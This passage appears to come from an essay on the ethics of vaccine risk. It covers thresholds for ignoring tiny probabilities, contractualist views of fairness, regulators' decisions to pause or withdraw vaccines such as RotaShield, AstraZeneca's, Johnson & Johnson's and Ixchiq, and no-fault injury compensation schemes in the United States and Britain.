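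Others chose different thresholds. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old handbook for actuaries, notes that the mathematician Condorcet reached a very different fraction and calls any such fraction arbitrary. American regulators have often treated a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million as negligible. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton set his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

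Ignoring all risks below a threshold seems at first to favour vaccines. Someone following Buffon's rule would ignore all ten complications in the earlier table except febrile seizures. Someone who applies the same threshold to every risk also cannot fear a rare side effect while ignoring an equally severe disease that is more common, because if the side effect is likely enough to exceed the threshold, so is the disease.

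A threshold for ignoring small risks supports refusal only when both the disease risk and the vaccine risk fall below it. Suppose the disease would seriously harm 8 in 100,000 unvaccinated people this year and the vaccine harms 1 in 100,000. Someone who follows Buffon counts both risks as zero. But a sore arm and perhaps a day of fever are likely enough to count, and with no counted benefit to outweigh them, declining the vaccine is the sensible choice.

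This conclusion depends on how the person groups the risks. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 8 in 100,000 adds up to about 8 in 10,000, which is well above Buffon's limit. The weekly risk is under 2 in a million. The size of the vaccine's risk also depends on grouping. If a leaflet lists 15 complications, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, each is negligible, but the chance of suffering at least one is about 1.5 in 10,000. Buffon's own example has the same problem. A man who faces and ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day has a 31% chance of dying within ten years.

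Defenders of thresholds can reply that people should apply them to a whole plan, such as never getting flu vaccines, rather than to each dose or week. That removes most of the arbitrariness, but few plans about health carry a total lifetime risk below 1 in 10,000, so people would usually still have to compare risks.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people may ignore a tiny chance when little is at stake, but not when the stakes are very high, when the choice affects many people, or when the same risk recurs many times. His example was a nuclear reactor with many components, each with a one in a million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. If engineers ignored each of these chances, a hundred reactors with a hundred components each would run the risk a million times in a hundred days, and a catastrophe would soon be likely.

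Parfit's argument explains why the United States was right to change its polio vaccine. A first-dose risk of 1 in 750,000 is far below Buffon's limit, but it meant roughly five cases among the about 4 million babies born each year. The argument also applies to refusing a vaccine, because an unvaccinated person's chance of starting an outbreak may be tiny, but an outbreak can reach hundreds of people.

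Without a threshold for ignoring tiny probabilities, a one in a trillion chance of some unimaginable disaster could outweigh every ordinary concern, which many philosophers find absurd. But a threshold low enough to prevent this, like Monton's, is billions of times lower than the risk of any known side effect or of any disease for which people have vaccines.

### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

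The remaining defence of caution is that a fair policy should be acceptable to each person it affects. If a vaccine merely spares people a short illness, the few it kills or disables lose far more than any one of the others gains. They could therefore object to the policy, however many people it helps.

These premises come from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory that an act is right only if people can justify it to every individual. Contractualists compare the strongest complaints individuals could make, and do not allow many small benefits to add up to outweigh one great loss. They need an account of risk, because a complaint can depend on a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (*ex ante*) or on what that person actually suffers (*ex post*).

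Johann Frick's case of the million children tests the two views. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a separate 999 in 1,000 chance of full protection. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes a third vaccine Frick considered, which fully protects 999,000 children but cannot work for the other 1,000, and doctors know who they are.

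Judged by final losses, the second vaccine is as bad as the third, since about 1,000 children will die either way, and officials should choose the first. Frick judged by prospects and preferred the second. Suppose life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale on which full health is 10 and death is 0. For a girl called Ann, the prospects are:

first vaccine: 8

second vaccine: 0.999 × 10 = 9.99

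Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second vaccine for her. The same is true of every other child, so officials can tell each family that they did what was best for that child. They could not say this to the families of the 1,000 named children under the third vaccine.

Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a version of the third vaccine case in which a computer failure has erased the names. The same 1,000 children are still certain to die, but as far as anyone can tell, each child's prospects are as good as under the second vaccine. On Frick's view, officials could therefore use a vaccine that they had to reject when they knew more.

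In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or shoot at the other 25, injuring those hostages and lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist must save her. If the boxes are opaque, so no one knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view favours letting one hostage die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make that death acceptable.

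Frick's partial answer is that officials may act without knowing who is vulnerable only if finding out would cost more than anyone could fairly expect them to spend. This rule is useful for real vaccines. Immune deficiencies raised the risk of paralysis from the oral polio vaccine by a factor of 3,200 to 6,800, so doctors who knew a child had such a condition could not justify the vaccine to that child's parents by quoting the average risk. No test could identify the people at risk of clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, and their average prospects were the best information anyone had.

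Judging by final losses can also permit vaccines that cause some deaths. If a vaccine kills 10 people in a million and prevents 100 deaths, people die whether or not it is used, and the strongest complaints on both sides are equal unless causing a death is worse than allowing one. Many contractualists would then choose the policy with fewer deaths. The view forbids only vaccines that kill a few people to spare others something much milder than death. But it would also seem to forbid air travel and road building, which kill some people for the convenience of the rest. Nearly everyone accepts those risks, which suggests that prospects matter a good deal.

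If they do, the fairness argument applies to people whose prospects a vaccine makes worse. In the spring of 2021, a healthy British adult in their twenties could make this argument about AstraZeneca's vaccine, at least counting only intensive-care admissions and clots. This is the individual's side of d'Alembert's contrast between the citizen and the state. Even people who accept such a risk willingly are owed something by those their vaccination protects, which is one argument for compensating people whom a vaccine injures.

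The same argument doesn't justify free-riding, even though at 80% coverage the vaccine makes the free-rider's prospects worse too. To judge a policy, people need to compare their prospects under it with their prospects under another policy that applies to everyone. In the example with an R₀ of 5, each person's risk of serious harm is 80 in 100,000 if nobody has the vaccine and 1 in 100,000 if everyone does. If a lottery exempted one person in five, the disease would still die out, and each person's risk before the draw would be 0.8 in 100,000. A free-rider takes one of those exemptions without entering the draw, and may leave too few for people who cannot safely have the vaccine.

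## Pausing or withdrawing a vaccine

A regulator who suspends a vaccine decides for every child in the country, rather than for one child as a parent does, and often has to decide before anyone knows whether the vaccine caused the reported illnesses.

### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can err by keeping a vaccine that does more harm than good, or by pausing or withdrawing one that does more good than harm. Both errors can lead to deaths, but the victims of the first are much easier to identify. If a baby falls ill a week after a dose, medical records show that the illness followed vaccination, but a baby who dies of the disease because the vaccine was unavailable looks like any other patient with that disease.

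Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that drug regulators are too cautious because newspapers will blame an official who approves a dangerous drug, whereas the people who die for lack of a useful one rarely know that it existed. Omission bias has the same effect. But regulators can also err in the other direction, because officials who have recommended a vaccine are reluctant to admit that it does harm. The FDA's handling of masking in 2021 suggests that they may not always look hard enough for such harm.

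A temporary pause can be right even if the vaccine will probably turn out to be safe. Suppose a vaccine prevents 10 deaths a month and, if the safety signal is real, also causes 40. Investigators need a month to find out. A pause saves lives on average if:

chance that the signal is real × 40 > 10

The regulator should therefore pause if that chance is above 25%. The threshold is lower when the disease is out of season or another vaccine is available, because a pause then does less harm.

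### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children, who can die of dehydration. In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it. In 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds into itself, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the difference was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer, Wyeth, listed the condition in the package insert as a possible side effect.

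By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Coincidence alone should have produced 10 to 14 cases in that week, because between one child in 3,000 and one in 2,000 has the condition before the age of one without any vaccine.

The number of reported cases was therefore no higher than expected. The reports were still worrying because doctors report only a fraction of such cases, so the true number was probably higher. Also, thirteen of the infants had fallen ill after their first dose, usually given at about two months, when intussusception is otherwise uncommon.

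The CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until at least November, and Wyeth stopped distributing the vaccine. In the United States rotavirus spreads mainly in winter, so children lost little protection during a summer pause. If the suspicion was right and the risk was 1 in 10,000, vaccinating every newborn would have caused about 33 cases a month.

Two large investigations confirmed the link between RotaShield and intussusception. In the two weeks after the first dose, intussusception was 20 to 30 times as common as expected, and after the second dose it was 3 to 7 times as common. The investigators found no increase after the third dose, or more than three weeks after any dose. The CDC estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and later reviews settled on about one. On 22 October 1999 the agency's advisers withdrew their recommendation, and Wyeth took the vaccine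 off the market.

### Was withdrawal right for the United States?

CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* (1999) put the American toll of rotavirus at 20 to 40 deaths and more than 50,000 hospital stays a year. About 4 million babies were born annually. In the poorest countries, by an estimate common at the time, one child in 200 died of the disease. Trials had reported that RotaShield prevented 69% to 91% of severe cases. If it prevented the same share of deaths, the comparison per 10,000 infants is:

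| | United States | Where 1 child in 200 dies |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 0.05–0.1 | 50 |
| Deaths prevented at 69% efficacy | 0.03–0.07 | 34.5 |
| Deaths prevented at 91% efficacy | 0.05–0.09 | 45.5 |
| Cases of intussusception caused | 1 | 1 |

In the United States, the vaccine would have caused at least ten cases of intussusception for every death it prevented. The CDC gave two reasons for stopping: intussusception is serious, and doctors believed they could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus with oral rehydration, a drink of water, sugar and salts. Nearly all infants with intussusception recover if they are treated promptly, but some need surgery, and 8 of the first 15 did. Supporters of withdrawal could also argue that these babies had been healthy, and that parents might distrust other childhood vaccines if doctors kept recommending this one.

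The expected-harm rule supports that decision less than one might expect. At the same efficacy, RotaShield would have prevented roughly 86 to 114 hospital stays per 10,000 infants. If it caused one case of intussusception per 10,000, that case would have to be about as bad as 90 stays for dehydration to cancel the benefit. If it caused two, each would have to be about as bad as 45 stays. Counting only deaths also favours the vaccine. If 1% of intussusception cases were fatal, a pessimistic figure for an American hospital, one case per 10,000 infants would mean 0.01 deaths, and RotaShield would have prevented at least three times as many.

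Rehydration was already available when those 50,000 children a year went to hospital, so it is a good argument for withdrawal only if parents and doctors would have used it much better afterwards. The CDC's advisers did call for a campaign to teach them to use it. The American decision is defensible, but mainly on grounds of trust and responsibility for injuring healthy children.

### The cost in poorer countries

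Where one child in 200 died of rotavirus, RotaShield would have prevented at least 34 deaths for each one it caused, even if every case of intussusception had been fatal. Its efficacy might have been lower in poor countries, where oral vaccines often work less well. Later rotavirus vaccines prevented only about half of severe cases in some African and Asian trials. But even at 40% efficacy, RotaShield would have prevented 20 deaths per 10,000 infants. If one infant in 10,000 died from a side effect, the vaccine would have needed only 2% efficacy to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

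The CDC warned in its notice that the decision might not suit places with more rotavirus disease. In 2000 the bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in the *BMJ* that the vaccine's benefits might well outweigh its risks in developing countries. But health ministers there would have had to defend giving children a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and Wyeth had stopped selling it. Two replacements, Rotarix and RotaTeq, each went through trials with more than 60,000 infants. RotaTeq reached the American market in 2006, but the WHO did not recommend rotavirus vaccination worldwide until 2009.

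Rotavirus was killing more than 400,000 children a year around 2000. The withdrawal of RotaShield can be blamed for only some of the deaths in that decade, because the vaccine was expensive and new vaccines usually took many years to reach poor countries. At 40% efficacy, it would have saved about 2,000 lives for every million infants vaccinated in the places with the highest death rates, but nobody knows how many infants there would have received it.

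### Did RotaShield increase the total number of cases?

In 2001 Lone Simonsen and colleagues examined hospital records from ten American states and found no clear rise in infant admissions for intussusception while RotaShield was in use. They suggested that the vaccine might have triggered the condition early in babies who would have had it anyway. If so, withdrawing the vaccine prevented fewer cases than the CDC believed.

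However, total admissions were a poor way to detect a small increase in risk. In the areas the CDC investigated, fewer than 13% of infants had received at least one dose. If the vaccine had added one case per 10,000 recipients, the total would have risen by only 3% or 4%, which ordinary variation from year to year could easily hide. If the vaccine had only made cases occur earlier, vaccinated babies should have had fewer cases than usual later on, but the investigations did not establish such a drop.

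Simonsen and colleagues raised a stronger objection in 2005. Babies older than 90 days had received 38% of first doses but accounted for about 80% of the cases that followed a first dose. That makes their risk about 6.5 times that of younger babies:

(80 / 38) / (20 / 62) = 6.5

The vaccine did not cause some of those cases, and cases with other causes also become more common at that age. Even so, giving the first dose only to younger babies might have prevented much of the harm without withdrawing the vaccine. Doctors now follow a similar age limit with the newer vaccines.

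Those vaccines can cause the same side effect, but the risk is at most about half of RotaShield's. American officials accepted that risk for almost two decades. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending a rotavirus vaccine for all infants, as part of a wider cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. According to *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, a federal court blocked key parts of the changes in March because officials had broken the law in remaking the CDC's advisory committee.

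### The European suspensions of 2021

Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots, including a death. Norway and Iceland did the same that day. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. German officials had found seven cases of clots in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, but had expected only about one. Britain, which had given far more doses, kept using the vaccine.

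On 18 March the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, though it could not rule out a link with the unusual clots. Germany, France and Italy resumed using the vaccine the next day. Several countries soon reserved it for older people, who had far more to gain from it. Denmark stopped using it in April. The country had other vaccines and few infections, and had already vaccinated most of the people at highest risk.

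Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the interruption in France and Italy and concluded that it would cause far more deaths from COVID-19 than it could prevent from clots, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. Their estimates were rough, and the result depends on what happens to the missed doses. Patients who get their dose a week late lose a week of protection, but the loss is much larger if they don't come back.

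YouGov polls found that the share of Spaniards who thought the vaccine safe fell from 59% in February to 38% after the suspensions, and the share of Italians from 54% to 36%. In Britain the share remained at 77%. Opinions of Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines barely changed. The polls cannot separate the effect of the suspensions from that of the clots, which would have made news anyway.

The decisions also affected countries with fewer alternatives. The Democratic Republic of Congo had received 1.7 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine but postponed its campaign in March because of the European suspensions. It later gave up 1.3 million doses so that other countries could use them before they expired.

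### The American pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which is also based on an adenovirus. Six recipients, all women aged 18 to 48, had developed blood clots in the brain along with low platelets, and one had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, which meant fewer than one case per million doses. Officials wanted to look for more cases and to warn doctors not to treat these patients with heparin, the usual drug for clots, because it might make their condition worse.

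The search found more cases, and when the pause ended after ten days, officials had confirmed 15, all in women. They put the risk at about seven per million among women under 50 and allowed the vaccine back with a warning. The pause did relatively little harm because most Americans getting vaccinated were receiving Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine. It mattered more for people whom clinics could reach only once, such as some homeless patients, because Johnson & Johnson's was the only single-dose vaccine.

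In YouGov's American polls, the share of people who considered Johnson & Johnson's vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37% after the pause was announced. Use of the vaccine never recovered, partly because of production failures at a Baltimore factory. In May 2022 the FDA restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take another COVID-19 vaccine.

The pause may also have put people off other vaccines, but this is harder to establish. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked at about 3.4 million in mid-April and then declined, which is consistent with such an effect. But by then the most eager people had already been vaccinated, so the number would probably have fallen anyway.

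### Does pausing protect trust?

Officials often defend a pause by saying that people will trust a system that visibly acts on a warning. Some evidence for this comes from Denmark, where the suspension was longest. Kim Sønderskov and colleagues surveyed Danes before and after the suspension and found that willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine held up. But Danes trust their government more than most people do, and they had other vaccines available.

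Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Danes and Americans read about an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine. A frank description of its drawbacks made participants less willing to have it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered their trust and did not make them more willing to have the vaccine.

That is good evidence for telling people about a side effect, but weaker evidence for stopping vaccinations. An agency can publish its figures and restrict a vaccine by age while everyone else continues to receive it, as Britain did. The polls suggest that a pause damages confidence in the suspended vaccine much more than in others. A regulator with several good vaccines can therefore reasonably pause one of them, whereas a country with only one should probably demand stronger evidence before pausing it.

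### Ixchiq and the difference between a traveller and a resident

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and joint pain, and the joint pain can last for months. The vaccine Ixchiq, made by the French company Valneva, contains a weakened live form of the virus. The FDA licensed it in November 2023 under a fast-track procedure because it produced antibodies that were likely to protect people, though nobody had yet shown that it prevented the disease.

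In April 2025, during a large chikungunya outbreak on the French island of Réunion, health workers began offering Valneva's vaccine, Ixchiq, to people over 65 with other illnesses. This group was in the most danger from the disease and, as it turned out, from the vaccine. France stopped vaccinating people over 65 within weeks, after three serious reactions in people over 80, one of whom died. By early May, Valneva had distributed about 80,000 doses, and regulators knew of 17 serious adverse events worldwide in recipients aged 62 to 89, two of them fatal. Several of these patients had an illness that resembled chikungunya.

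The European Medicines Agency barred Ixchiq for people aged 65 and over in May, then lifted the ban in July and advised doctors to use the vaccine only when the risk of infection was significant. The FDA recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over in May and ended it in early August. On 22 August it suspended the vaccine's licence, citing further serious cases and the lack of confirmed benefit. Valneva withdrew its American applications in January 2026.

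A hypothetical calculation shows how the European and American decisions could both be reasonable. Suppose the vaccine seriously harms 2 in 10,000 older people and prevents 80% of infections, and that 2% of infections at that age are serious. The break-even chance of infection is:

0.0002 / (0.8 × 0.02) = 1.25%

A chikungunya outbreak infected a third of the people on the island of Réunion in 2005 and 2006. If older residents had a 30% chance of infection, the vaccine would prevent 48 serious illnesses per 10,000 of them and cause 2. For travellers with a 1 in 1,000 chance of infection, it would prevent only 0.16 per 10,000 and still cause 2. Most American users were travellers. They also had an alternative in Vimkunya, a chikungunya vaccine containing no live virus, which the FDA licensed in February 2025.

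A single ban or approval cannot suit both groups. The American suspension could also do harm if an outbreak reached a US territory or if other governments copied the decision. But there was real doubt about Ixchiq's benefit, and the break-even chance of infection cannot be calculated without knowing the vaccine's efficacy.

### No-fault compensation

Even when a regulator is right to keep a vaccine in use, a few people will suffer serious harm from it. A no-fault scheme pays them without requiring them to prove that a company or doctor was negligent, and in most cases nobody was. Everyone the vaccine protects contributes a little, so the injured person does not bear the whole loss.

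The United States set up its National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven some manufacturers out of the market and led others to raise prices (KFF, *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, 2026). A tax on each dose funds the program. If a patient develops a listed injury within a set time after a vaccine, the court normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused their injury.

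The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the US vaccine injury compensation scheme. Its *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that from 1988 to 1 August 2026 the scheme accepted 13,310 claims, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion, including legal fees. A decision usually takes two to three years. In the 2025 financial year the scheme paid about $207 million, or about 70 cents for each of the roughly 300 million doses that manufacturers distribute annually.

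From 2006 to 2024, HRSA counted nearly two compensated claims per million vaccine doses (11,050 claims for 5,652 million doses), so the usual figure of one per million is too low. For rotavirus vaccines the rate was 0.4. These rates are a poor guide to how often vaccines cause grave side effects, because most awards are settlements and because the list of covered injuries has, since 2017, included shoulder injuries caused by the injection itself. The limit on payments for a death, or for pain and suffering, is still $250,000, and would have to be about $700,000 today to match its value in 1988.

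The scheme does not cover COVID-19 vaccines, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms. Those claims go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for emergencies. It demands stronger proof, pays no legal fees and has no appeal to a court. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these figures for COVID-19 claims up to 1 June 2026, about a fifth of which may concern treatments or other products:

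| COVID-19 claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Still awaiting a decision | 6,745 |
| Denied: medical records not submitted | 2,944 |
| Denied: missed the one-year deadline | 2,633 |
| Denied: insufficient proof or no covered injury | 1,457 |
| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 264 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |

Only 1.5% of decided claims succeeded. But three-quarters of the refusals were for missing records or a missed one-year deadline, so they don't show whether a vaccine caused the injury. Among claims that reviewers judged on the evidence, about 7% succeeded. The deadline is especially hard to defend for a new vaccine, because doctors may take months to recognise a side effect.

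Many lawyers and health experts want Congress to move COVID-19 vaccines into the older scheme, according to KFF. The health department instead proposed a rule in July 2026 on COVID-19 injuries within the emergency programme, as CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reports. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* describes plans for a list of injuries presumed to be caused by the vaccines. Such a list could spare people with established side effects, such as myocarditis, from each having to prove causation. If officials also listed conditions without good evidence that the vaccines cause them, the payments would look like official findings of harm.

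Britain's Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme, which began in 1979, is simpler and harsher. It makes a single tax-free payment, set at £120,000 in 2007, to people left at least 60% disabled by a vaccine, or to the families of people who died from one. Someone assessed at 55% gets nothing, and someone who needs lifelong care gets the same amount as someone assessed at 60%. By the end of 2024 the scheme had received more than 16,000 claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accepted fewer than 200. Recipients may still sue the manufacturer.

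### The American measures of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced changes to how the government identifies, investigates and responds to health problems after vaccination. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, founded an anti-vaccine group before he took office. The National Institutes of Health has opened a clinic to treat and study people who report such problems. The department also wants to make VAERS easier to use, pay doctors for reporting to it, and require electronic health records to capture adverse events.

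Jake Scott, a doctor writing in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, welcomes easier reporting but objects to the payments and the clinic. He argues that both will collect unverified claims that a vaccine caused an illness, so recorded injuries will rise whether or not actual injuries do.

His worry about the payments is reasonable. But more complete reporting could still reveal a rare harm sooner if researchers then compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, as they did after the 15 reports about RotaShield. The clinic could help patients whom other doctors have dismissed, and it might discover how a vaccine causes an illness, as laboratories did for the clots of 2021. But its patients will all have come because they suspect a vaccine, so even a careful study of them could not establish how often vaccines cause their illnesses.
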